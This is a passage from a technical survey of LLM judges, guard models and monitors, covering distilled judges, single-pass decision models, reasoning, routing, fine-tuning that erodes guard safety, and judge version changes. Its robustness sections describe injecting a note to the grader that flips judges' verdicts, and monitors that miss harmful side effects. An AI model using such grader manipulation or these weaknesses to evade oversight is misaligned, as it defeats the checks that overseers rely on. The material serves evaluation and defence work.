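To test for it, they had two teachers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, write feedback and verdicts for the same pairs of answers, and trained a separate copy of the 7B model Mistral on each teacher's output. They then gave both students pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer on purpose, for example by including errors or drifting off topic. They repeated this with two sets of training pairs, and compared the students with human preferences on ordinary answers from MT-Bench:

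| Training pairs | Teacher | Accuracy on MT-Bench | Accuracy when GPT-4's answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ | GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 26.9% |
| AutoJ | GPT-4 | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| Preference Collection | GPT-3.5 | 68.1% | 31.4% |
| Preference Collection | GPT-4 | 73.4% | 25.3% |

GPT-4's students did better than GPT-3.5's on the ordinary benchmark and 6 to 9 points worse on the bias test. But most of the problem isn't specific to the teacher. GPT-3.5's students also failed on about 70% of the pairs, presumably because the bad answers GPT-4 wrote still looked polished.

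The preference comes partly from the written feedback. When Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs where both teachers gave the same verdict, GPT-4's students still did 5 to 7 points worse on the bias test. The researchers report that this gap was smaller than before, but it shrank for only one of the two training sets. In the examples they examined, GPT-4 praised qualities typical of its own writing, such as rich detail and many citations, and a student then missed that an answer was off topic.

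They propose adding a second, smaller model as an assistant. It helps filter out doubtful verdicts, lists the serious flaws in each answer, and rewrites the teacher's feedback based on those flaws. They report that this reduced the bias while keeping accuracy high on six benchmarks.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) found a related bias in which judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model it descends from or that descends from it, or from another model in the same family. According to the paper, this bias is harder to detect than previously known ones. It matters for distillation because developers also use large models to write training data for generators, so a judge distilled from GPT-4 could favour a generator that learned from GPT-4. An owner can check for this bias by collecting human labels on pairs where one answer comes from the teacher or one of its students,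 then comparing how often the judge and the humans prefer that answer.

### Fast single-pass judges

Another way to make judging cheaper is to use a decision model, which writes nothing. It takes a text and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option after a single pass through the network. The company TypeSafe introduced the first, Jev, in September 2026, and many others followed. Decision models aren't necessarily distilled. Kev-4B, for example, learned mostly from public classification datasets and generated records.

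Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 14 decision models with four generative judges on eleven benchmarks. GPT-5.6 took part twice, once with reasoning and once without. The other two generative judges were Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned, and Claude Haiku 5.5, which did not. The table shows eight of the 14 decision models and all four generative judges. The first column is accuracy on JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and the last is accuracy on the long-document benchmark that Tang and colleagues built:

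| Judge | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Swayed by a note to the grader | Verdicts that change with answer order | Accuracy, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 3.0 | 0.4% | 9.1% | 45.9% |
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 2.4 | 0.0% | 10.6% | 69.8% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 1.9 | 23.3% | 11.4% | 70.8% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 81.1% | 3.8 | 4.7% | 7.7% | 70.8% |
| Mercury-Decide | 79.7% | 6.7 | 49.0% | 12.9% | 64.0% |
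| Span-02 | 77.1% | 10.2 | 20.2% | 17.4% | 68.7% |
| Clef | 76.0% | 13.2 | 17.7% | 21.1% | 58.8% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 5.8 | 32.2% | 38.6% | 55.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 5.6 | 2.3% | 29.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4% | 7.5 | 2.3% | 9.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | 3.8 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 82.7% |
| Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 8.7 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 71.8% |

Five decision models were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on all five main benchmarks. Differences of up to 6.6 points counted as indistinguishable, so this doesn't prove the models are equal. The judges that reasoned were clearly better on JudgeBench.

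The gap nearly closed when GPT-5.6 worked out one short reference answer per question and the decision models only checked whether each response agreed with it. Eleven of them then reached 90.3% to 93.4% on JudgeBench. When picking the best of 16 responses, Jev with a reference was about as accurate as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and cost about half a cent per question instead of about 8 cents. The method needs questions with a single right answer. On a set of precise formatting instructions, giving Kev-4B a reference lowered its accuracy to 28%, compared with 50% when it worked through a checklist.

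### Where accuracy is a poor guide

Two public leaderboards rank decision models on general tasks that include no judging. Their scores correlated strongly with judging accuracy, at 0.96 over 12 models and 0.95 over nine. Without the three Kev models, which are weak on both, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.78.

The leaderboards don't measure calibration or robustness, and a model's rank is a poor guide to either. Jev and Span-02 score within about a point of each other on both leaderboards, but Span-02's expected calibration error (ECE) is five times Jev's. Mercury-Decide had the third-best judging accuracy of the 14 models but was the easiest to manipulate.

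Expected calibration error ranged from 1.9 to 13.2 points among the decision models and from 3.8 to 8.7 among the generative judges. Jev, DReX-Max, d1-ultra and a model called d1 were better calibrated than every generative judge. These results don't establish that small judges are better calibrated than large ones, because DReX-Max has 27 billion parameters and the makers of the other three haven't published their sizes. The comparison is also uneven, since the figures for the two reasoning judges come from about 1,500 verdicts on two benchmarks and the others from about 4,800 verdicts on four.

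Opus's high ECE comes at least partly from underconfidence. It was right on about 93% of its pairs, so overconfidence can account for at most 7 of the 8.7 points. Opus also had the best Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome (lower is better). It scored 0.061, compared with 0.119 for Jev. Jev's probabilities matched its accuracy more closely on average, but Opus separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

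To test robustness, Subramanian added a note to the worse answer, telling the judge that the answer had been checked and deserved the better rating. All the judges had instructions to ignore such claims. The note reversed 0% to 49% of the decision models' correct verdicts and at most 2.3% of the four generative judges'. The decision models' single pass isn't the cause, because the note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, a small generative judge that wasn't one of the four, compared with 32.2% for Kev-4B, a decision model with the same number of parameters.

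The form of the question mattered too. Asking Jev to check each answer against a list of criteria, instead of choosing between two answers, cut the note's success rate from 23.3% to 4.9%. But after the same switch, a fake system message reversed 21.7% of DReX-Max's verdicts, up from 5.1%. An owner who changes the form of a judge's question should therefore repeat the robustness tests, even if the model is the same.

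On long inputs, even the strongest decision models were 10 to 12 percentage points less accurate than GPT-5.6. Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 78.0% at 4K tokens to 59.3% at 8K. d1-ultra scored low instead because its context window holds only 32K tokens, so it rejected many of the longer items, and these rejections counted as mistakes. It scored 73.8% on the items it answered.

The study also included 292 records of AI agents using websites, where each judge decided whether the agent had succeeded. Kev-4B and Haiku were about equally good at ranking successes above failures, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.887 and 0.874. At a threshold of 0.5, however, Kev-4B recognised 88.0% of the successes and Haiku 34.8%, but Kev-4B also accepted many more failures as successes. For harmful side effects, Kev-4B's probability never went above 0.425, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged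 none.

### Adding or removing reasoning

Running the same model with and without reasoning shows more directly what reasoning contributes. For GPT-5.6, Subramanian found:

| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (correctness) | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| RewardBench 2 (best of 4) | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Picking a correct answer from 16 | 74.4% | 91.2% |
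| Correlation with human helpfulness ratings | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Cost per 1,000 JudgeBench verdicts | $3.29 | $6.76 |

Reasoning helped most when the judge had to work out whether an answer was correct. It did not affect how well the judge agreed with people about how helpful an answer was. An owner who removes reasoning to save money may therefore find that the judge performs about the same on general chat but much worse on mathematics.

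Small judges can gain even more from reasoning. Letting Qwen3.5-4B reason for up to 4,000 tokens raised its JudgeBench score from 65.6% to 84.0%, about the same as GPT-5.6's score without reasoning. But Qwen3.5-4B then took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, while Kev-4B took 0.7 seconds.

Reasoning greatly reduced GPT-5.6's position bias. The order of the answers changed 9.7% of its JudgeBench verdicts without reasoning and 1.4% with it. Reasoning reduced other biases much less. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an angry tone without changing its content, GPT-5.6 kept only 9% of its verdicts without reasoning and 14% with it. When they added a book citation to the worse answer, it kept 67% without reasoning and 71% with it.

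Reasoning can make guards and monitors worse at the strict false positive rates that operators often need. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that it improved overall accuracy at detecting unsafe content and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but could lower recall at those rates. One possible reason is that a model tends to give extreme scores after reasoning to a conclusion. If a monitor gives its top score to most unsafe items but also to 2% of harmless ones, any threshold that brings the false positive rate down to 1% will miss all the unsafe items with that score. A monitor that makes more mistakes overall but spreads out its scores could catch more unsafe items at that limit.

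Subramanian's results show how much tied scores can matter. When the generative judges rated 16 responses from 1 to 6, typically 10 to 15 of them shared the top score. Changing the scale to 1–100 reduced this to 2 to 4, and Opus's rate of picking a correct response rose from 67.3% to 90.7%.

Owners may hesitate to drop written explanations because they seem useful for auditing. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) gives a reason to rely on them less. In the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of answers with false labels attached. On one set of 100 pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Neither judge mentioned the labels in any of its explanations. However, the judges had to give their verdict before their explanation, so the explanation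 could not have influenced the choice. The result is a reason for caution about explanations written after the verdict, but it doesn't show that reasoning written before the verdict is equally uninformative.

### Sending uncertain items to a larger judge

An owner doesn't have to choose one judge for everything. As with re-scoring a quantized model's close calls, a cheap judge can grade every item and pass the uncertain ones to a better judge. Subramanian set this up with Opus as the second judge. He used 30% of each benchmark to find the lowest confidence threshold that brought accuracy within a point of Opus's, then applied that threshold to the remaining 70%:

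| Benchmark | First judge | First judge alone | Share sent to Opus | Combined accuracy | Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Jev | 87.5% | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| LLMBar | pplx-decider | 90.0% | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| LLMBar | Kev-4B | 78.2% | 80% | 91.0% | 91.7% |
| JudgeBench | Jev | 81.5% | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| JudgeBench | pplx-decider | 81.5% | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Jev | 82.0% | 0% | 82.0% | 90.5% |

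On LLMBar, pplx-decider and Opus together matched Opus alone at about a fifth of the cost. Kev-4B saved little because it had to pass most items on to Opus. It makes more mistakes than pplx-decider, and its confidence is a less reliable sign of which answers are wrong.

Routing failed on RewardBench 2. The 78 items used to set the threshold happened to be easier than the rest, so Jev seemed good enough alone and sent nothing to Opus. Subramanian concludes that an owner needs a few hundred labelled items from the material the judge will grade.

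The threshold is also specific to the first judge. If the owner replaces that judge with an overconfident student, combined accuracy could fall even if the student is just as accurate on its own. No threshold catches mistakes that the first judge makes with high confidence, which could include verdicts swayed by a note to the grader. Sending a random sample of the confident verdicts to the larger judge as well would reveal some of these mistakes.

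## Fine-tuning on a new domain

A guard that works well on general chat may flag too many ordinary questions about drug doses, so a medical service might fine-tune it on medical examples. The tuned guard will usually do better on medical text, but it may also give different verdicts on the general chat it used to handle well. A test set with only medical examples can't reveal that change.

### How forgetting happens

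Fine-tuning makes many small changes to a model's weights, each meant to lower the loss on the new examples. A step of size η changes the loss on the old task by roughly

change in old loss ≈ −η · (gradient of old loss) · (gradient of new loss)

The gradient of a loss measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. When the gradients for the new and old tasks point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on the new task also improves the old one. The old task's loss rises when the gradients point in opposing directions. The training algorithm never calculates that loss, so nothing counteracts the rise. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes as a model overwriting earlier knowledge while it learns something new.

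Suppose the owner of the medical guard collects 2,000 harmless questions that it wrongly flagged and trains it to answer "safe" to all of them. Training can easily lower the loss on these questions by making "safe" more likely on every input. False positives would fall, but so would unsafe recall. If the training set also included unsafe medical questions and some of the guard's old training data, making "safe" more likely on every input would raise the loss on the unsafe examples.

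Several studies have reported that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with training on fixed answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* suggests this is because the model keeps sampling its old behaviours and retains those that still earn a reward. But *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found catastrophic forgetting with both methods on a series of reasoning tasks with images, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Drift on the new task predicted forgetting only when the old and new tasks were similar, so the change in a guard's medical verdicts is a poor estimate of the change in its verdicts on general chat.

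### Guard models tuned on harmless instructions

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three guards, each on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with answers. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The study then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched the guard's outputs for keywords that indicate refusing or complying. Outputs with neither kind of keyword counted as ambiguous.

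The researchers also looked inside the guards, using the hidden state at the last token of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, some of them repeated. Class distance is the distance between the average harmful and average harmless hidden state. The Fisher score divides that distance by the spread within the two groups:

Fisher score = |μ_harmful − μ_harmless| / (σ_harmful + σ_harmless)

A high score means the groups are well separated. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two versions of a guard. It computes the similarity between every pair of prompts in each version, then measures how well the two sets of similarities match, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match.

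| Guard | Version | Refusals | Ambiguous | Class distance | Fisher score | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | Original | 85% | 15% | 12.19 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | With penalty | 75% | 20% | 11.36 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| WildGuard 7B | Original | 35% | 65% | 11.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| | Fine-tuned | 5% | 90% | 7.94 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| | With penalty | 20% | 80% | 8.64 | 1.08 | 0.86 |
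| Llama Guard 3 8B | Original | 5% | 90% | 12.34 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| | Fine-tuned | 15% | 75% | 9.97 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| | With penalty | 25% | 65% | 11.25 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

Hossain and colleagues argue that a guard is more fragile than a general model because its judgment is concentrated in a few directions in its hidden states. In Granite Guardian, 77% of the movement caused by fine-tuning was in the 32 directions they had identified as most relevant to safety.

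Their remedy adds a term to the loss that protects those directions:

total loss = task loss + λ · Σ (w_j · d_j)²

Here d_j is how far a probe prompt's hidden state has moved along direction j since the start of fine-tuning, and w_j is the weight of that direction. The algorithm averages the sum over the probe prompts, then adds up the averages from several layers. It raises λ when the penalty's gradient conflicts with the task's, and lowers λ when they agree. The formula for the weights uses the size of the hidden states along each direction, without reference to the model's output, although the paper presents the weights as an approximation of Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the output is to a change. With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts and WildGuard refused 20%.

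### Lost judgment or lost format

Each of the 20 prompts accounts for 5 percentage points of the refusal rate. Granite Guardian's fall from 17 refusals to none is far too large to be chance. WildGuard's fall from seven to one has a p-value between 0.02 and 0.04 on a one-sided McNemar's test, depending on which prompts changed. Llama Guard's rise from one refusal to three could easily be chance.

A bigger problem is that the researchers counted refusals by searching for keywords. A guard normally labels a text "safe" or "unsafe" and doesn't apologise or decline, so this search can miss correct verdicts. Before any fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 "refused" only 5% of the harmful prompts, although it caught 66% of short unsafe texts in *LongGuard*. The keyword score evidently isn't a good measure of its recall.

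The training data also consisted of instruction-following examples, not classification examples. A guard that learned to write replies instead of labels would produce ambiguous outputs even if it could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. An owner adapting a guard to medicine would normally train it on medical texts labeled in its usual format, which should be much less disruptive.

Granite Guardian's internal measurements are also suspicious, because its class distance, Fisher score, CKA and the cosine similarity between its old and new hidden states all fell to exactly zero. All-zero hidden states would explain these four figures and the unusable outputs. A numerical fault in the training or measurement is therefore a plausible alternative to forgetting, and the penalty's apparent success might partly come from avoiding that fault.

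Hossain and colleagues recommend CKA and the Fisher score as primary signs of a guard's health, but WildGuard's Fisher score rose slightly while its refusals fell. The fine-tuned WildGuard and Llama Guard also both had a CKA of 0.83, although WildGuard's refusals fell and Llama Guard's rose. These measures might provide an early warning, but they can't replace checking the verdicts.

In a larger test on four benchmarks, the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe reply from WildGuard rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning, and fell to 3.6% with the penalty. The larger test treats WildGuard as a chatbot and measures whether its replies are unsafe, not whether it fails to flag unsafe text. Neither test measures false positives, so a guard that refused everything would get a perfect score.

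Chat models provide better evidence of what fine-tuning damages. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests the model answered harmfully rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate was still at least 52% when they chose the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, so avoiding conflicting gradients is not enough to preserve safety. The gradient formula above holds only for small steps, and Guo, Chen and colleagues found that the loss on refusals had become much more sensitive to changes in the final layers.

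They argue that the model still recognised harmful requests but no longer turned this recognition into refusals. When they translated the hidden states at each layer into words, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words grew more. Copying the final layer's hidden state from the original model restored 97% of the preference for refusing, but this is weak evidence because that hidden state directly determines the next word. It is more persuasive that training on ten safety examples brought the harmful reply rate to zero, since ten examples seem too few to teach a model what is harmful from scratch. This training could still have made the model refuse more in general, which exam-style benchmarks would mostly miss.

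Larger training sets did damage ability. When all of the same Llama model's weights were trained on 5,000 examples, its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to guessing. With LoRA, the score was 65.3%. LoRA also kept the harmful reply rate at 2.4% after 100 examples, but it reached 44.8% after 5,000.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) more directly separates loss of ability from failure to follow the answer format. Training a model to reason in Greek lowered its average score on English benchmarks from 75.7 to 68.0. A small amount of extra training on the answer format raised it to 76.7, so the model had not lost the ability. The same extra training recovered only 4.1 of the 7.3 points lost on Greek benchmarks. Fine-tuning can also make models worse at judging. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025), models learned a new policy and then judged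 whether responses were harmful. Two standard training methods substantially lowered accuracy in one of the three policy settings, though formatting could also explain part of the drop.

A guard's owner can separate these problems by counting the outputs that contain a readable verdict, then comparing the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at the point where the verdict should appear. If the probability of "unsafe" relative to "safe" still tends to be higher for unsafe texts than for harmless ones, training on some format examples or setting a new threshold may be enough. If it doesn't, the guard has lost some of its ability to judge, and the owner should retrain it on data that includes old examples or go back to the previous version.

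### Fine-tuned judges as narrow classifiers

Fine-tuning can also make a judge less flexible. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four early judges built on open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The judges did well on their own test sets. JudgeLM, for example, scored 82.4% on its test set, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4.

The four fine-tuned judges did much worse on other kinds of judging. Prometheus was trained to grade single answers, and it scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test set when it had to choose between two. Having it grade each answer separately and comparing the grades raised this to 54.2%. On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks more polished, the four judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

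Changing the instructions often had little effect. Auto-J scored 58.3% on a test of factual accuracy with a prompt about accuracy, and 59.6% with its usual general prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept their normal output format when instructed to reason first.

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned the judges into classifiers for one task. As further evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a classifier about 20 times smaller, on JudgeLM's data, and it scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set. However, they compared the tuned judges with GPT-4, not with the same models before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of the judges' inflexibility. Open models have also improved greatly since then.

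The judges' confidence still helped predict their accuracy outside their training data. On a safety benchmark, JudgeLM was right on 82.5% of a random half of the pairs, but on 95.1% of the half where it was most confident, as measured by how concentrated its output probabilities were. An owner could use low confidence to identify unfamiliar cases and send them to a larger judge.

### Newer answers and unseen questions

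Singh and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on how long a fine-tuned judge stays useful. They treat the questions and the responses as separate distributions and vary one at a time.

The researchers used olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. They divided the models that wrote the answers into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. The weak group stands for older models and the strong group for newer ones. Each pair of answers given to the judge contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the judge could not rely on differences in style between models.

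Three models were trained as judges on explanations from GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only explanations that reached the right verdict, direct preference optimization (DPO) used right and wrong explanations side by side, and a third approach combined the two methods. The judges were tested on pairs shown in both orders and got credit for a pair only if both verdicts were right, so random guessing would score 25%.

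Let J_weak be a judge trained on the weak models' answers and J_strong one trained on the strong models' answers. The subscript on Acc gives the answers in the test:

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it moves to newer answers, and RefreshAdvantage is the gain from training a judge on newer answers instead. The table gives both for questions that did not appear in training:

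| Judge | Training | J_weak, weak answers | J_weak, strong answers | J_strong, strong answers | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% | −4.2 | +0.3 |
| | DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% | −5.5 | +7.0 |
| | SFT and DPO | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% | −4.0 | +2.0 |
| | DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% | −1.6 | +4.3 |
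| | SFT and DPO | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | −3.5 | +7.6 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| | DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% | −3.2 | +4.4 |
| | SFT and DPO | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | −6.2 | +5.9 |

FutureProof is negative in every case, which Singh and colleagues interpret as a failure to generalise to newer answers. But the same three models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong models' answers before any training. That drop averaged 3.5 points, almost the same as the trained judges' 3.6, so the strong models' mistakes may just be harder to spot.

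RefreshAdvantage is the better measure because it compares two judges on the same answers. Newer training data helped in all nine cases, by 4.1 points on average. The paper attributes the largest gain, 7.6 points, to Mistral 24B trained with DPO and says that larger judges benefit more from DPO. But its table of raw scores shows the 7.6-point gain for Ministral 8B trained with SFT and DPO. With DPO alone, Mistral 24B gained less than Llama 8B.

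Judges trained on the strong answers usually still judged the weak ones adequately. Their accuracy on weak answers ranged from 3.3 points below J_weak's to 2.1 points above it. On MMLU-Pro, the gains from newer data were smaller, between 1.3 and 4.4 points.

An owner may prefer to update an existing judge instead of training another from scratch. To test this, Singh and colleagues took the DPO judges trained on weak answers and trained them for one more pass on strong answers:

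| Judge | Weak answers, before and after | Strong answers, before and after | Strong answers, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% → 40.1% | 33.9% → 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.4% → 55.3% | 54.9% → 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 68.6% → 66.8% | 65.4% → 66.1% | 69.7% |

The paper describes continued training as a more balanced way to adapt, but these scores are disappointing. Only the Llama judge clearly improved on strong answers, and all three judges remained about 4 points behind those trained from scratch on strong answers. FutureProof moved closer to zero for the two Mistral-family judges, but mostly because they got worse on weak answers.

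Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on new answers to questions from the training set. In 17 of 18 comparisons on DeepScaleR, accuracy was 2.1 to 10.2 points lower on unseen questions than on these. Mistral 24B with SFT and DPO had the largest drop, from 81.3% to 71.1%. The untrained models did about equally well on both sets, so the unseen questions weren't much harder. A test set that reuses training questions with new answers would therefore overstate the judge's accuracy on new questions.

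These unseen questions were still olympiad mathematics. The study did not test a mathematics judge on law or medicine, where the drop could be larger.

### Variation between training runs

Two models fine-tuned on the same data can behave differently. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two general models on each of two harmless instruction datasets. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which control random choices in training, such as the order of examples. They then measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

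After four passes through one dataset, the share for a 1B Llama model ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. Some of this variation came from randomness in the models' replies. When the researchers tested each model repeatedly, the fine-tuned models' results generally varied more than the originals'.

They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This did far less damage than training on the original human-written answers, so most of the harm came from the content or format of the new data, not from fine-tuning itself. It may help to write new training examples for a judge or guard in a style close to its existing outputs.

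The variation between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found is a reason to be careful with any fine-tuned model, although they did not test overseers. One good run doesn't guarantee that a second run with the same settings will be as good. The owner should test the exact version that will go into use, and train several versions before deciding that one dataset or method is better than another.

### New languages and new threats

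Owners often extend a guard to more languages, and an average score can hide poor performance in one of them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard can score well in English but much worse in other languages because its training never gave it practice making judgments in them.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested a guard with 0.8 billion parameters on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. Additional training on corrective examples cut missed harmful responses by about three quarters, from 1,531 to 360, but false positives by only about one quarter, from 1,999 to 1,482. The guard's average F1 was 83.1, compared with 78.1 for a Qwen guard five times its size.

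The guard missed roughly 7.5% of the about 4,800 harmful responses. It missed 4.6% in English and 22.2% in Hindi. The conversations were the same in every language, so harder topics in Hindi can't explain the difference. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the developers used the guard's failures on this benchmark as starting points for the corrective examples.

Repeated updates don't always cause serious forgetting. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes an automated system that updates a guard at the security company Sangfor. Over two months, the system released updates for 14 of 15 new threat scenarios without human intervention. After six updates, a guard with 1.7 billion parameters did better on six emerging threats than fixed guards with up to 9 billion, and it retained its general screening ability.

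### Separate experts and frozen guards

An owner can also leave the old guard unchanged and train a separate one for the new domain. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built such a system, RouteGuard, in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. A router reads each conversation and chooses among five small experts, or none if the conversation looks safe. The system reports every violation the chosen experts find.

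To add a domain to RouteGuard, the developer trains a new expert, leaves the old experts frozen, and retrains the router on a 20% sample from all the domains. Mo and colleagues added five domains in sequence and compared RouteGuard with fine-tuning a single guard on each new domain. The single guards got worse at identifying the category of a violation, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance. The comparison gives RouteGuard an advantage, because its router was retrained on examples from old domains and the single guards apparently were not. Training the single guards on the same sample would show how much of the benefit comes from freezing the experts.

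When all the training data was available from the start, RouteGuard had little advantage on familiar sources. Its best category F1, averaged over the 15 categories, was 71.0, compared with 70.5 for the best single guard. On data from two sources that neither had trained on, the scores were 31.0 and 28.9. Specialisation helped much more in some domains than in others, as the F1 scores for guards with 0.6 billion parameters show:

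| Domain | Specialised expert | Single guard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 |

A separate expert therefore seems most useful when the new domain is unlike the old ones. In agent safety, for example, deleting a user's emails without permission is a violation, but a guard trained on harmful text might not recognise it as one.

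Freezing an expert preserves its verdicts on the texts it receives, but retraining the router can change which texts those are. If the router stops sending some cyberattacks to the cybersecurity expert, the system will miss them even though that expert hasn't changed. An owner who adds an expert should run old items through the whole system and check where the router sends them.

Some newer systems avoid retraining the guard. *LiSA* (2026) keeps the guard fixed and gives it a memory of policies derived from users' corrections. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) mainly revises a written list of permitted and forbidden intentions, and tests each revision on examples not used to write it. These revisions can still change verdicts on earlier cases, but the owner can read what changed and restore the previous text if the results are worse.

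## Replacing the judge with a newer version

A newer version of a judge can differ from the old one in its training data, training method, size and style of reasoning, and the provider may also run it on different software. Quantization changes only the precision of the judge's weights. The owner usually can't separate the changes in a new version or predict their combined effect, so it is more practical to compare the two versions' judgments of the same items.

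### Three ways a score can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, give a simple model of how a judge produces a score. A judge assesses an item x, such as a research proposal, on several criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. These assessments form a list, z(x). Version v of the judge then gives the score

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

The weights w_v determine how much each criterion counts, the offset b_v raises or lowers every total equally, and the increasing function g_v converts the total into a score on the judge's scale.

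Suppose there are two criteria, soundness and novelty. The old judge weights them equally, has no offset, and reports the total unchanged. Proposal A has 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, so it scores 6. Proposal B has 3 and 8, so it scores 5.5. A new version could differ in three ways:

- Shifted origin: the offset becomes −1, so A scores 5 and B scores 4.5. A is still ahead, but if the pass mark is 5.5, both proposals used to pass and now both fail.
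- Changed order: the weights become 0.25 for soundness and 0.75 for novelty, so A scores 5 and B scores 6.75. B is now ahead.
- Lost resolution: g becomes almost flat, for example 7 + 0.1 × (total − 6). A scores 7.0 and B scores 6.95, and a judge that reports whole numbers gives both a 7.

If the new weights are just the old ones multiplied by a positive constant c, the new score depends only on the old one. Undoing the old judge's g and offset recovers its weighted total, which then goes through the new judge's formula:

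s_new = g_new(c · (g_old⁻¹(s_old) − b_old) + b_new)

When the balance between the criteria changes, no such conversion exists. For example, a proposal C might score 4 for soundness and 8 for novelty. The old judge gives both A and C a 6, but the judge with the changed weights gives A a 5 and C a 7, so a conversion table would have to turn a 6 into both a 5 and a 7. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend recalibrating when the origin has shifted, rescoring when the order has changed, and withholding the judge when it has lost resolution.

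Nobody can observe z(x) directly, so the scores can show which kind of change occurred but not which weights changed. The model also assumes that both versions make the same assessment on each criterion and differ only in how they combine those assessments, which is often doubtful.

### Three replacements on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of models with public weights, which let them fix the exact versions. The judges scored research proposals based on machine learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026, for which the researchers had human reviewers' scores and lists of verified flaws. Of these proposals, 48 served as anchors, including 12 clean ones and 12 flawed ones. The Qwen and Gemma comparisons below use 220 proposals from the remaining pool, and the Mistral comparison uses 300.

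| Replacement | Average shift, anchors | Average shift, pool | Separation of clean and flawed | Rank agreement (τ) | Tied pairs | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 (27B) | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 0.61 | 18% | 37% |
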